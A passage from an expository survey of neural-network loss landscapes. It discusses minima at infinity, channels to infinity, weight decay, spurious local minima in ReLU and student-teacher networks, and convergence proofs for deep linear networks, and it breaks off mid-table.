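- Deep sigmoid networks with one neuron per layer and a single data point. The one-neuron example shows that two data points are enough to break this.
- Matrix sensing, which means recovering a low-rank matrix from linear measurements, if the measurements roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix.
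- Approximating a rank-one matrix with no zero entries by a rank-one product, with the sum of absolute errors as the loss.

The matrix with the missing entry doesn't meet the condition for matrix sensing. A matrix whose only nonzero entry is in the missing position has rank one, and all its measurements are zero, however large the entry is.

The loss can decrease along a path to infinity without gradient flow following that path. Liang, Sun and Srikant (2019), in *Revisiting Landscape Analysis in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the loss (xyz − 1)² falls towards 1 along the points (−1/k, √k, 1/k) as k grows. But this is the loss of a deep linear network, so its gradient flows stay bounded and don't follow that path. Boundedness is much harder to prove for networks with nonlinear activations. Josz and Li leave it open even for sigmoid networks large enough to fit their data exactly.

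### Removing bad minima by adding a neuron

The difference between finite minima and minima at infinity became important after a surprising theorem. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Adding One Neuron Can Eliminate All Bad Local Minima*, take any network f(x; θ) for classifying data into two classes and add one exponential neuron to its output:

f(x; θ) + a exp(w·x + b)

They also add a penalty λa²/2 to the loss. If the original network can classify all the training data correctly and the loss function is of a smooth hinge type, every local minimum of the new loss is global, and its θ is a global minimum of the original loss. The original network can have any architecture. *Elimination of All Bad Local Minima in Deep Learning* (Kawaguchi and Kaelbling, 2019) extends the result to regression and multiclass classification by adding one neuron per output. It allows any differentiable convex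 loss function, including squared error and cross-entropy.

Because the extra neuron is exponential, changing a and changing b affect its output in the same way, but changing a also changes the penalty. Both derivatives are zero at a stationary point, so a = 0 there and the neuron is inactive. When a = 0, the loss doesn't depend on w and b, so all nearby values of w and b also give local minima. The derivative with respect to a must therefore be zero for all of them. Exponentials with different w are varied enough that this can happen only if no change to the outputs would lower the loss.

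Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi (2019), in *Eliminating All Bad Local Minima from Loss Landscapes*, reduced the idea to a form that doesn't need a network. For any loss L(θ) with minimum zero, let

L̃(θ, a, b) = L(θ)(1 + (ae^b − 1)²) + λa²

The same argument gives a = 0 at any stationary point of L̃. The derivative with respect to a is then −2L(θ)e^b, which is zero only if L(θ) = 0, so every stationary point of L̃ is a global minimum.

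But gradient flow gains nothing from this. The equation for θ is

θ' = −(1 + (ae^b − 1)²)∇L(θ)

which is the original flow multiplied by a positive number. So θ follows exactly the same curve as before, somewhat faster, and ends in the same bad minimum. Meanwhile b goes to infinity and a shrinks so that ae^b stays close to 1. If L = ℓ at the bad minimum, L̃ tends to ℓ, with an excess of about λe^(−2b). This makes b grow like ½ ln(4λt), so with λ = 1 it reaches only 7.6 after a million units of time. Sohl-Dickstein and Kawaguchi leave readers to decide whether the construction is "trivial, deep, or both".

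Adding the exponential neuron can change the path of θ, so it sometimes helps. But Kawaguchi and Kaelbling prove that if θ is fixed at a point that isn't a global minimum, the new loss has no local minimum in the neuron's parameters. Gradient flow therefore either moves towards a global minimum or sends those parameters to infinity. In one of their examples, the original loss has a bad local minimum near θ = 0.2 and a global minimum near θ = 0.8. With the neuron added, θ can still converge to 0.2 while the neuron's parameter b diverges.

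In another example, the network outputs 2 and the target is 1. The neuron can contribute the missing −1 as b goes to infinity and a goes to zero from below. The new loss then tends to zero while the original network still outputs 2. The neuron stays active in the limit, whereas at a finite minimum it would be inactive. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling suggest monitoring the norm of the neuron's parameters to detect this kind of failure.

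These constructions show that having no spurious local minima is a weak guarantee by itself, because one can modify almost any loss to have this property without improving where the flow ends up.

### Channels to infinity

The examples so far are built by hand. Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025), in *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, found that similar behaviour is common in small networks trained from ordinary random initializations and usually involves a pair of neurons.

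Suppose two hidden neurons have input weights w + εΔ and w − εΔ, where Δ is a unit vector, and output weights c/2 + a/(2ε) and c/2 − a/(2ε). As ε shrinks, the input weights become equal and the output weights diverge with opposite signs. The difference between the two neurons, divided by 2ε, approaches a derivative, so their combined output tends to

c σ(w·x) + a(Δ·x) σ'(w·x)

The second term is a *gated linear unit*, a linear function of the input multiplied by the gate σ'(w·x). For softplus neurons, the gate is the logistic function, which varies between 0 and 1. Two ordinary neurons can only approximate this unit, and the approximation improves as the weights grow.

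The error in the output is of order ε², so the loss is a constant plus hε² for some number h. If h is positive, the flow keeps reducing ε and the output weights keep growing. The excess loss is proportional to 1/D², where D is the difference between the output weights, and under the flow D' is proportional to 1/D³. So D grows like t^(1/4), as p does in the matrix example, and making the weights ten times larger takes 10,000 times as long.

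To measure how often training ends up in such a channel, Martinelli and colleagues trained 4,420 networks with an accurate solver for gradient flow. Most had one hidden layer of 2 to 16 neurons and 2 to 16 inputs, and a few had two or three hidden layers. The targets were a variant of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem in optimisation, and random functions of four degrees of roughness. They counted a run as a channel if

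- the norm of the parameters exceeded 1,000;
- two neurons had input weights pointing in almost the same direction, with a cosine distance below 0.001;
- more than 90% of each update went into the parameters of those neurons.

Channels were common on every data set, and more so on rougher targets. They appeared with softplus, erf and sigmoid neurons and in every layer of the deeper networks. Sometimes three or more neurons formed a channel.

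The final losses in channels were similar to those at finite minima, so the channels in these experiments, unlike the trap at 4.5, seem no worse than the other places where training ends. Martinelli and colleagues give an example with two neurons in which the best solution lies at the end of a channel, so the flow has to diverge for the loss to converge to its infimum.

They did not prove in general that the channels lead to minima at infinity. Their solvers never stopped inside a channel, but 1/ε never exceeded a few hundred. To reach larger values, they repeatedly halved ε and let the flow settle again, and the loss kept falling at the predicted rate. For the two-neuron example, they calculated h and found it positive at the end of both channels. The weight norm in a long run is better evidence here than in the experiments of Kranz and colleagues, because the theory predicts how it should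 grow.

In ordinary training, a channel looks like a flat minimum because the loss barely changes along it, but the largest curvature across it grows like 1/ε². Gradient descent with step size η becomes unstable once a curvature exceeds 2/η, so it stops making progress when ε is about √η. Martinelli and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent and Adam easily enter the channels of the two-neuron example but get stuck near the entrance.

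Duplicating a neuron creates lines of stationary points, and channels run parallel to these lines. Petzka and Sminchisescu (2018), in *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks*, use duplicated neurons to construct suboptimal minima in sigmoid networks of any width. They find that some of these minima are at finite points and others exist only in the limit of infinite weights.

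### Does weight decay help?

Weight decay adds a penalty c‖θ‖² to the loss. This makes the loss coercive and so rules out minima at infinity, but it can turn them into finite minima.

In the one-neuron example with c = 0.01, the penalised loss at (4, 1) is 4.55 + 0.17, or about 4.72, while on the line w₂ = 0 it is at least 5. The penalised loss is coercive, so it has a lowest point in the region w₂ ≥ 0. That point can't be on the line, where the loss is higher than at (4, 1), so it is a local minimum. It lies near (3.63, 0.92), where the loss is also about 4.72. The global minimum, near (−3.77, −2.98), has a loss of about 0.80. So the flow from an open set of starting points still misses the global minimum, but it now ends at an ordinary spurious local minimum.

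A stronger penalty removes this minimum. It still exists at c = 0.06 and is gone at c = 0.07. But at that strength the penalty also distorts the good solution, where the original loss is about 0.87 instead of 0.5.

The missing-entry example behaves the same way. With c = 0.0001, the point with p = 10 and q = 0.1 has a penalised loss of about 1.04, below the barrier at 2. So a local minimum exists with a value between 1 and 1.04, while the global minimum value is 0.0004. In the channels of Martinelli and colleagues, the penalty eventually outweighs the small gain from growing the weights, and the flow stops inside the channel.

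A carefully chosen penalty can avoid creating bad minima, at least if "bad" means misclassifying training data. In their 2019 paper, Liang and colleagues respond to the problem with the exponential neuron, whose penalty controls only some of the weights. They instead penalise every weight, in a network with one hidden layer of neurons that output max(0, z)². For each neuron with output weight aⱼ, input weights wⱼ and bias bⱼ, the penalty is

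(λⱼ/3)[|aⱼ|³ + 2(‖wⱼ‖² + bⱼ²)^(3/2)]

Suppose there are more neurons than training examples, no two examples have the same input, and the loss function is logistic or a smooth hinge. Then for almost all small enough λⱼ, the penalised loss is coercive and the network classifies every training example correctly at every local minimum. A similar result holds for deep convolutional networks whose last hidden layer is wide enough.

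How small the λⱼ must be depends on the data. The theorem rules out both bad minima and divergence, but it doesn't prove that the flow reaches a minimum. It doesn't establish that the saddles are strict, and the C² escape theorems don't apply because the activation function's second derivative has a jump.

With ordinary weight decay, deep linear networks show a different trade-off. *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network* (2022) had already reported that weight decay creates bad minima in networks that have none without it. Chen, Jiang and Wang (2025), in *A Complete Loss Landscape Analysis of Regularized Deep Matrix Factorization*, classified every stationary point of

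‖W_L⋯W₁ − Y‖² + λ₁‖W₁‖² + … + λ_L‖W_L‖²

where Y is the matrix to approximate. With two layers, every stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. With three or more, there can be spurious local minima.

The three-weight loss (xyz − 1)² + λ(x² + y² + z²) shows why. Near the origin, the penalty is quadratic in the weights and the gain from increasing them is only cubic, so the origin is a local minimum for every λ > 0, with value 1. If x = y = z = w, the other stationary points with w > 0 satisfy

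w⁴ − w + λ = 0

For λ = 0.01, the roots are about 0.01 and 0.997. The larger root is the global minimum, with value 0.03, and the smaller one is a saddle on the boundary between the two basins. If all three weights start within about 0.01 of zero, the flow converges to the origin. Weight decay enlarges the origin's stable set in this network from zero volume to positive volume.

When λ is above about 0.397, the origin becomes the global minimum and the nonzero solution becomes the spurious one. At λ of about 0.472, the two roots merge into a non-strict saddle. Above that, only the origin remains.

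For networks with three or more layers, Chen and colleagues prove that the strict saddle property holds unless the product of the λ's equals one of finitely many values, such as the one at which the roots merge. So weight decay almost always gives a deep linear network the strict saddle property it otherwise lacks, but it can also create spurious local minima.

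## Are the non-global stationary points of network losses all saddles?

No, although in some simpler problems every non-global stationary point is a saddle. Most nonlinear networks can have spurious local minima at finite points, and escape theorems don't rule out convergence to them. If the loss f is analytic, every flow that starts in some small ball around a local minimum θ* ends at the loss f(θ*), and if θ* is isolated, it ends at θ* itself. Near θ* the loss never drops below f(θ*), and Łojasiewicz's inequality bounds the remaining length of the flow's path from θ by a constant times a power of f(θ) − f(θ*). A flow that starts close enough to θ* therefore converges to a stationary point nearby, and by the same inequality, all stationary points nearby have the loss f(θ*).

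### Dead neurons

The smallest example is the loss (x₂ max(x₁, 0) − 1)² from the last section, where a flow that starts with x₁ negative stays at loss 1 although the infimum is 0. This is the squared error of one ReLU neuron with input weight x₁ and output weight x₂, trained to output 1 on the input 1. When x₁ is negative, practitioners call the neuron dead. Small changes to the weights don't affect its output, so every such point is a local minimum with a Hessian of zeros.

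A neuron can also die during training. Where x₁ is positive, the flow keeps x₁² − x₂² constant, as in the two-weight network. If x₂ is negative, both weights move towards zero. When |x₂| > x₁, x₁ reaches zero first and the flow stops there, because a positive x₁ would raise the loss. For example, the flow from (1, −2) ends at (0, −√3). When x₁ > |x₂|, x₂ crosses zero first and the flow continues to a global minimum. If both weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution, half of the runs start with a dead neuron and in another eighth the neuron dies during training, so 62.5% of runs end with a loss of 1.

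If a network sums the outputs of ten such neurons, all ten start dead in only one of 1,024 runs on average. The region where they are all dead still exists, but a random start rarely lands in it.

### Where every bad stationary point is a saddle

Every stationary point of the rank-one approximation loss ¼‖xxᵀ − M‖² from the first section is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Let λ₁ > 0 be the largest eigenvalue of M and v₁ a corresponding unit eigenvector. The gradient is (xxᵀ − M)x, so a stationary point is either zero or an eigenvector of M whose squared length equals its eigenvalue λ. The Hessian is ‖x‖²I + 2xxᵀ − M. Its curvature in the direction v₁ is −λ₁ at the origin and λ − λ₁ at a stationary point with λ < λ₁. Both are negative, so these points are strict saddles. The remaining stationary points, where λ = λ₁, are the global minima.

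The University of Washington lecture slides *Non-convex Optimization Landscape* list matrix factorisation, matrix sensing, matrix completion, tensor factorisation and two-layer networks with quadratic activations as problems of this kind. In *Spurious Valleys, NP-hardness, and Tractability of Sparse Matrix Factorization with Fixed Support*, Le, Riccietti and Gribonval (2021) also cite results for phase retrieval, the recovery of a signal from measurements that have lost their signs. They note that many of these results hold only with high probability under a random model of the data. The slides don't give these conditions, which matter because three of ten runs got stuck on the 2×2 matrix with a missing entry, a matrix completion problem.

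Le and colleagues showed that if some entries of the two factors must stay zero, finding a solution within a small tolerance of the best one is NP-hard in general, though they found families of zero patterns for which the problem is easy and the landscape has no bad valleys. The loss may also approach its infimum only as the weights diverge. Suppose a lower-triangular matrix times an upper-triangular one should equal the 2×2 matrix with 0 on the diagonal and 1 off it. The top-left entry is a product of two weights, so one of them would have to be zero, but the entries next to it need both to be nonzero. If those two weights are 1/k and the others are ±k with suitable signs, the only error is 1/k² in the top-left entry, so the loss tends to zero as k grows.

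Linear networks with squared error have no spurious local minima at any depth. For nonlinear networks, positive results usually require a lot of width. *Small nonlinearities in activation functions create bad local minima in neural networks* (Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie, 2018) cites a proof that a network with one hidden layer and at least as many neurons as training examples has no spurious valleys, meaning that from any point some path lowers the loss towards its infimum without ever going uphill. This rules out isolated bad minima, but not flat ones. The single ReLU neuron above meets the width condition because it has one training example. From its dead point (−1, −1), raising x₂ to 1 and then x₁ to 1 never increases the loss, but gradient flow doesn't take this path because the gradient at the start is zero.

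### Stuck at the best straight line

Yun and colleagues proved that ReLU networks with one hidden layer have spurious local minima on almost every realistic data set. Their theorem assumes squared error, one output, at least two hidden neurons, distinct inputs, and targets that no linear function fits exactly.

Take the inputs 0, 1 and 2 with targets 0, 0 and 1. One neuron fits them perfectly by computing max(0, x − 1). The best straight line is x/2 − 1/6, which has a loss (half the sum of squared errors) of 1/12, or about 0.083. A network can reproduce this line on the data as

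max(0, x/2 + 1) − 7/6

The neuron's inputs at the three data points are 1, 1.5 and 2, all well away from the kink at zero. After any small change to the weights, the three outputs still lie on a straight line, and no line has a lower loss, so this is a local minimum. Adding neurons doesn't remove it if their inputs are also positive on all the data, because a sum of straight lines is a straight line. The loss in this region is a polynomial, so the argument at the start of this section applies, and gradient flow from an open set of starting points converges to a loss of 0.083.

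The theorem also covers almost linear activations, with slope 1 + ε for positive inputs and slope 1 for negative ones. If ε = 0, the network is linear and the best line is a global minimum. For any positive ε, the same point is still a local minimum with the same loss, but two neurons can now cancel each other's linear parts and leave ε times a ReLU, which output weights of size 1/ε scale up to a full ReLU. In the example, the infimum of the loss is 0.083 at ε = 0 and 0 for every positive ε.

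Bad local minima can also occur without ReLU. Yun and colleagues construct a data set of three examples on which a network with two hidden neurons has a bad local minimum with sigmoid, tanh, arctan, ELU or SELU activations. At that minimum, the network outputs ⅓ for every example and has a loss of ⅓, although other weights fit the data exactly. Because this is a single constructed data set, it shows only that smoothness doesn't rule out bad local minima.

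Neither theorem establishes how often training ends at these points. In a wide ReLU network with random weights, the kinks of some neurons usually fall among the data, and then the straight-line argument doesn't apply.

### Students and teachers

Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, measured how often training gets stuck. They used a fixed "teacher" network that outputs the sum of max(0, vᵢ·x) over k neurons, where the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, and trained a "student" network of the same form with n neurons to match it. The loss is half the expected squared difference between the two outputs when x follows a standard normal distribution. If n ≥ k, the student can copy the teacher, so the minimum loss is 0.

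For each size up to n = 20, they ran gradient descent from 1,000 random starts:

| Teacher neurons k | Stuck runs, n = k | Stuck runs, n = k + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 13 | 73% | 1.5% |
| 15 | 80.3% | 10.1% |
| 17 | 89.7% | 20.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |

With two or more extra neurons, no run got stuck. But the middle and right columns rise in the same way, except that the right one starts at a larger k. A second extra neuron may also only delay the problem until k is larger, and Safran and Shamir caution that larger networks could still have bad minima.

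They proved that these points really are close to local minima and not just places where descent slowed down. Suppose that at the final point the gradient norm is at most ε, every curvature is at least λ > 0, and the third derivative in any direction is at most B nearby. Moving a distance t then changes the loss by at least

−εt + λt²/2 − Bt³/6

If ε is tiny, this is positive at some small distance r, so the loss everywhere on the sphere of radius r is higher than at its centre. The lowest point in the ball must therefore lie in its interior, which makes it a local minimum. For k = n = 6, the smallest curvature is about 0.0047, the radius is about 10⁻⁷ and the loss is about 0.025. These bounds were checked with exact arithmetic to rule out rounding errors.

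In that minimum, five student neurons nearly match five of the teacher's neurons, and each also has a component of about 0.31 along the sixth teacher neuron. The remaining student neuron points away from the sixth, with a component of −0.60. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) groups the minima of such networks into families by how many student neurons point against the teacher's, and different families have different loss values.

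### What extra neurons change

Kenji Fukumizu and Shun-ichi Amari showed in 2000 that a stationary point of a network's loss becomes a line of stationary points when one neuron is split in two. Suppose that the neuron contributes aσ(w·x) to the output. The two neurons that replace it both have input weights w, and their output weights are γa and (1 − γ)a. For every γ, the network's output is the same and the gradient of the loss is still zero.

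To see whether the flow can leave this line, move the two neurons apart. Shift the first one's input weights by su/γ and the second one's by −su/(1 − γ), where u is any direction and s is small. The first-order changes in the output cancel, and what remains changes the loss by approximately

s² uᵀBu / (2γ(1 − γ))

With half the mean squared error as the loss, B is the average over the data of e(x)aσ''(w·x)xxᵀ, where e(x) is the network's output minus the target. The denominator is positive for γ between 0 and 1 and negative outside that range. If the smaller network was at a minimum that curves upwards in every direction, the signs of B's eigenvalues settle the matter:

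| Eigenvalues of B | 0 < γ < 1 | γ < 0 or γ > 1 |
|---|---|---|
| all positive | local minima | strict saddles |
| all negative | strict saddles | local minima |
| some of each | strict saddles | strict saddles |

Splitting a neuron usually turns a bad local minimum into a line of strict saddles, but some lines have segments that attract the flow. A network that ends on such a segment computes the same function as the smaller network, so the extra neuron doesn't reduce the loss.

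Martinelli and colleagues, who found the channels to infinity from the last section, also measured how often this happens. They trained networks with one to five hidden neurons on a function of two variables, using 100 to 1,600 random starts for each size. Between 10% and 30% of runs ended on attracting segments when the networks had no biases, and almost none did when biases were added.

A bias enlarges B from 2×2 to 3×3, which makes its eigenvalues less likely to all have the same sign. They do in about 29% of random symmetric 2×2 matrices with Gaussian entries and 5% of 3×3 ones. B isn't random, but the drop in the experiment is about the same as for random matrices. For networks with several outputs or layers, an attracting segment also requires a second matrix to be exactly zero, which Petzka and Sminchisescu consider extremely unlikely in practice.

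Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, applied the idea to the student networks. Averaging over Gaussian inputs smooths out the ReLU kinks, so this loss is C² wherever no neuron's weights are all zero. They proved that at any non-global minimum of a student no wider than its teacher, some neuron can be split, in any proportions, to give a saddle with a descent direction, provided the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to at most k. They couldn't prove the assumption about lengths, but it held at every minimum that gradient descent found for n = k between 6 and 100, and splitting any neuron at those minima would have given a saddle.

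This helps explain why one extra neuron made such a difference in the table, but it covers only minima inherited from smaller networks, and a wider student can have new ones. Extra neurons also make the loss less well behaved near the global minima. With n = k, the loss has curvature of at least 0.09 in every direction there. With n > k, it isn't convex in any neighbourhood of a smooth global minimum, and Łojasiewicz's inequality fails with μ = ½, the case that gives exponential convergence.

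For other teachers, adding neurons to the student never removes all spurious local minima. In *Removing spurious minima for planar features by skip connections*, Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues (2026) use a teacher with two inputs and three ReLU neurons, whose weight vectors have length 1 and point at angles of 0°, 150° and 240°. They proved that the loss has a spurious local minimum for every student with three or more neurons, and checked the proof in Lean, a proof-checking program.

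The bad minimum remains a minimum after splitting because the input has only two dimensions. Lengthening a ReLU neuron's input weight vector has the same effect as raising its output weight, so only changing the vector's direction can separate two copies of the neuron. In a plane, a vector can turn only clockwise or counterclockwise, so B effectively has one eigenvalue. For one of the student's three neurons that eigenvalue is positive, so splitting the neuron into any number of copies still leaves a local minimum. Safran and colleagues' experiments used at least six dimensions, and at least one eigenvalue was always negative.

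Zimmermann and colleagues found that a linear skip connection, a trainable term b·x added to the output, removes these minima. It works because

max(0, z) = |z|/2 + z/2

The skip connection can supply the linear part z/2 of the ReLU, so the neurons only have to match the |z| part. A student neuron that points directly away from a teacher neuron then does as well as one that points the same way, since |z| is the same for both. Their theorem shows that every local minimum with non-negative student output weights has zero loss if the teacher's output weights are positive, its weight vectors lie in a plane and the student is at least as wide as the teacher. They conjecture that the result also holds when the teacher's weight vectors don't lie in a plane.

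### Bad minima from finite samples

Much of this work uses the population loss, which averages over all possible inputs, whereas training uses the average over a finite sample. For smooth losses, a large enough sample usually preserves a good landscape, because the gradients and Hessians of the two losses are close. Zimmermann and colleagues could extend their skip-connection theorem to finite samples only for minima that remain the lowest point within a fixed distance.

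Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, showed that a good landscape can be lost when the loss has kinks. Their problem is robust phase retrieval, which isn't a neural network. The aim is to recover a vector x* of length 1, up to its sign, from the squares of n Gaussian measurements aᵢ·x*. The loss is the average of

|(aᵢ·x)² − (aᵢ·x*)²|

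The population loss has global minima at x* and −x*. Its other stationary points are a local maximum at the origin and a sphere of saddles, perpendicular to x* and about 0.44 from the origin. The curvature along x* is about −1.57 on that sphere, so they are all strict saddles. But with d ≥ 4 dimensions, the probability that the sample loss has a spurious local minimum stays above 0.136 as n tends to infinity. These minima are sharp, meaning the loss rises at least in proportion to the distance from them. The ones in the proof get closer to the sphere of saddles as n grows.

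Wang and colleagues explain the mechanism with a function of one variable,

−t² + ᾱ|t|

where ᾱ is the average of n standard normal numbers. The population version is −t², which has a maximum at 0. For any finite n, ᾱ is positive with probability ½, and then 0 is a local minimum because |t| is larger than t² close to zero. More data makes ᾱ smaller but doesn't change the probability that it is positive. With n = 10,000, ᾱ is typically about 0.01, so the flow is trapped only within 0.005 of zero. If the noise were ᾱt instead, it would just move the maximum to ᾱ/2.

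In phase retrieval, each measurement produces kinks where aᵢ·x equals aᵢ·x* or its negative. Where the kinks of d measurements cross, they can hold x in place in every direction. A rough count gives the number of minima:

- There are about nᵈ ways to choose the d measurements.
- About one crossing point in n lies within roughly 1/√n of the sphere of saddles.
- The remaining measurements push x with a random force of order √n in each of d directions, and the kinks can resist only a fixed amount. The force is small enough with probability of order n^(−d/2).

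Multiplying these gives n^(d/2−1), so in four dimensions the expected number of bad minima near the sphere grows in proportion to n. Rare samples with very many minima could produce a large average, so Wang and colleagues also bounded the variance to get the probability of 0.136.

In their experiments with d = 4 and between 12 and 64 measurements, more than half of the samples had a bad minimum. In 100 dimensions, a subgradient method with added noise (gradient descent adapted to losses with kinks) usually recovered the signal once there were more than about four measurements per dimension, even when it started close to the sphere of saddles. So the bad minima are common, but few runs seem to end at one. The sample loss of a ReLU network also has kinks, but nobody has shown that the same thing happens there.

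### The random-function picture

These findings fit poorly with the 2014 random-function argument, described in the first section, that bad local minima should be rare in large networks. To model a ReLU network as a random function, Choromanska and colleagues assumed, among other things, that whether a path through the network is active doesn't depend on the input. Neither they nor Dauphin and colleagues proved anything about the losses people train on.

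Real networks have structure that these models leave out. A dead neuron gives curvatures of exactly zero, and duplicated neurons give lines of stationary points. The minima that Safran and Shamir found are highly symmetric, with the same few numbers repeated throughout the weights. The share of training runs that ended in them also rose with network size, from 0.3% at six neurons to 94% at twenty, whereas the random-function argument would lead us to expect a fall.

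The prediction that the remaining minima have low loss was more accurate. The average loss of the stuck students was 0.025 for k = 6 and 0.033 for k = 20, while a network that always outputs zero has a loss of about 3.9 and 35 respectively. But this doesn't hold in general, because the minima of Yun and colleagues have the same loss as the best linear fit, however wide the network is.

The random-function argument also counts stationary points, and their number is a poor guide to where training ends. Gradient flow avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point, however many there are, so nearly all runs can end at a few minima, as they did for the student networks with twenty neurons. Robust phase retrieval has many bad minima, but their basins seem to be so small that descent usually misses them.

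## When do escape results add up to a proof of reaching a global minimum?

An escape theorem becomes a proof that almost every flow reaches a global minimum if the loss meets four conditions:

1. Every flow stays bounded.
2. Every bounded flow converges to a stationary point.
3. The starting points from which the flow converges to a saddle or a local maximum have total volume zero.
4. Every local minimum is global.

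Łojasiewicz's inequality gives the second condition for every analytic loss, and the third is also easy to establish if all the saddles are strict. The first and fourth usually take most of the work, and the conclusion no longer follows if either is dropped. The 2×2 matrix with a missing entry fails only the first condition, and that is enough to keep some flows from reaching a global minimum.

### Deep linear networks

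A deep linear network with N layers has the loss

½‖Y − W_N⋯W₁X‖²

where the columns of X are the training inputs, the columns of Y are the targets and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. Bah and colleagues went through the conditions for this loss, assuming only that XXᵀ is invertible, which means that the inputs span the whole input space.

Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that, under some conditions on the data, a two-layer network of this kind has no spurious local minima, and they conjectured the same for deeper ones. Kenji Kawaguchi proved the conjecture in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima* (2016). Every stationary point that isn't a global minimum is a saddle, and the saddle is strict if the product of the middle matrices, W_{N−1}⋯W₂, has the highest rank the narrowest layer allows.

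To show that flows are bounded, start with the product W = W_N⋯W₁. A huge W would give huge outputs on some training inputs, and the loss never rises, so W stays bounded. That isn't enough, because the factors of a bounded product can be huge. The conserved differences between neighbouring layers, Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ, close the gap. In

WWᵀ = W_N⋯W₂W₁W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ⋯W_Nᵀ

replace W₁W₁ᵀ by W₂ᵀW₂ plus a constant matrix, then do the same with W₂W₂ᵀ, and so on up to the last layer. What remains is (W_NW_Nᵀ)ᴺ plus terms of lower degree. If s is the largest singular value of W_N, then s²ᴺ is at most ‖WWᵀ‖ plus a polynomial in s of degree 2N − 2. A large s would violate this, so W_N stays bounded. The squared norms of the other layers differ from that of W_N only by constants, so they stay bounded too. The loss is a polynomial, so every flow converges to a stationary point.

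That leaves the saddles. The components of the best linear fit have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the singular values of Q = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)^(−1/2), and each component the network has learned lowers the loss by σ²/2. As in the classification by Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz, a saddle is strict at any depth if the network has learned a component of strength σ but not a stronger one of strength σ'. Rotating the learned component towards the stronger one by a small angle t lowers the loss by about σ(σ' − σ)t², and this can be done by changing only the first and last layers. So from almost every start, the flow ends with the k strongest components for some k.

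With two layers, k is always as large as it can be. If the network has learned fewer components than it has room for, its hidden layer has a direction v that either receives nothing from the first layer or sends nothing through the second. Suppose we add (t/κ)vwᵀ to the first layer and tκuvᵀ to the second, where u and w belong to a missing component of strength σ. The product gains t²uwᵀ, which lowers the loss by σt². The change also disturbs the components already learned, which raises the loss by a term of order t², but we can make its coefficient as small as we like by choosing κ. So these points are strict saddles as well, and the flow reaches a global minimum from almost every start.

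### Why the rank might fall short

With three or more layers, Bah and colleagues prove only that the flow converges to a point with the k strongest components, for some k that depends on the start. They don't rule out a k too small for a global minimum, because these points can be non-strict saddles. If the component strengths are 3, 2 and 1 and the flow stopped at k = 2, the loss would be 0.5 above its minimum.

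They conjecture that this happens only for a set of starts with zero volume. Nobody seems to have proved the conjecture in general, and a survey, *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025), still lists non-strict saddles as points the flow might in principle not avoid. The blow-up method doesn't settle it either. Achour and colleagues show that a saddle of this loss is weakly strict if the number of layers that are zero equals the degree of the first non-zero term in the Taylor expansion. This covers the origin, but when k is at least 1, no layer is zero, so the result doesn't apply.

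The conserved differences are enough to prove the conjecture for some networks. In a three-layer network, a saddle with the k strongest components is non-strict only if all three matrices have rank k. Then W₂ᵀW₂ − W₁W₁ᵀ is a difference of two matrices of rank k, so its rank is at most 2k. The flow conserves this matrix, and if the first hidden layer has more than 2k neurons, its rank is higher than 2k for almost every start, so the flow can't end at such a saddle. For example, in a network with ten outputs and 100 neurons in the first hidden layer, k is at most 9 at any saddle, so 2k is at most 18. The conjecture is therefore true for this network under the mild data conditions of the classification by Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz.

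The argument gives a weaker guarantee when the hidden layers are narrow. It fails with four or more layers, where the first and last matrices can block new components while the matrices between them have higher rank.

The experiments of Bah and colleagues agree with the conjecture. They solved the flow numerically for networks of 2 to 20 layers, mostly autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input through a narrow layer. The flow converged to the best solution, more slowly for deeper networks. They also started a two-layer network exactly on the stable set of the saddle at zero, by making the second layer the negative transpose of the first. With a single hidden neuron, the exact solution shrinks like 1/√(2e^(2λt) − 1), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of XXᵀ. The computed solution first moved towards zero, but then moved away, probably because of rounding errors, and slowly approached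 the optimum.

### The same result for gradient descent

Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2021), in *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*, extended these theorems to gradient descent. This is harder because finite steps don't conserve the differences between layers. The first-order changes cancel, as they do for the flow, but each step leaves a change of order η²‖∇f‖², where η is the step size. If η is small enough, each step also lowers the loss by at least a fixed fraction of η‖∇f‖². The total decrease can't exceed the starting loss, so the differences drift by at most a constant times η, however many steps there are.

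Approximate balance is enough to bound the layers. If the differences never exceed δ in size, then

‖Wⱼ‖² ≤ ‖W‖^(2/N) + (N + 1)²δ

where ‖·‖ now stands for the largest singular value. For three layers with a product of size 8 and δ = 0.1, no layer can be larger than about 2.4. The iterates therefore stay bounded and converge to a stationary point. The step size that guarantees this shrinks with depth only like a power of N.

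The permitted step size depends on the loss and balance at the start, so the result holds for almost every start within a bounded set. The step size must be constant or tend to zero no faster than 1/k at step k. Steps that adapt to the current iterate aren't covered. As with the flow, the iterates converge to a global minimum for two layers and to the best solution of some rank for more than two.

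### Two ReLU neurons

The other loss for which the whole argument works comes from a nonlinear network. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* uses the student and teacher networks of Safran and Shamir, with two neurons each and inputs in d dimensions, but allows any angle up to 90° between the teacher's unit weight vectors, v₁ and v₂.

This loss is coercive because the student's two outputs are never negative, so they can't cancel, and a long weight vector always gives a large error. The loss is also an explicit function of lengths and angles, simple enough for a version of Łojasiewicz's inequality to hold, so the flow converges.

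The landscape took the most work. The stationarity equations force both student vectors into the plane of the teachers plus at most one perpendicular direction, and a symmetry argument reduces the remaining cases to two dimensions. When the teachers are at right angles, the stationary points with both student vectors non-zero are as follows, up to swapping the students:

| Student vectors | Loss |
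|---|---|
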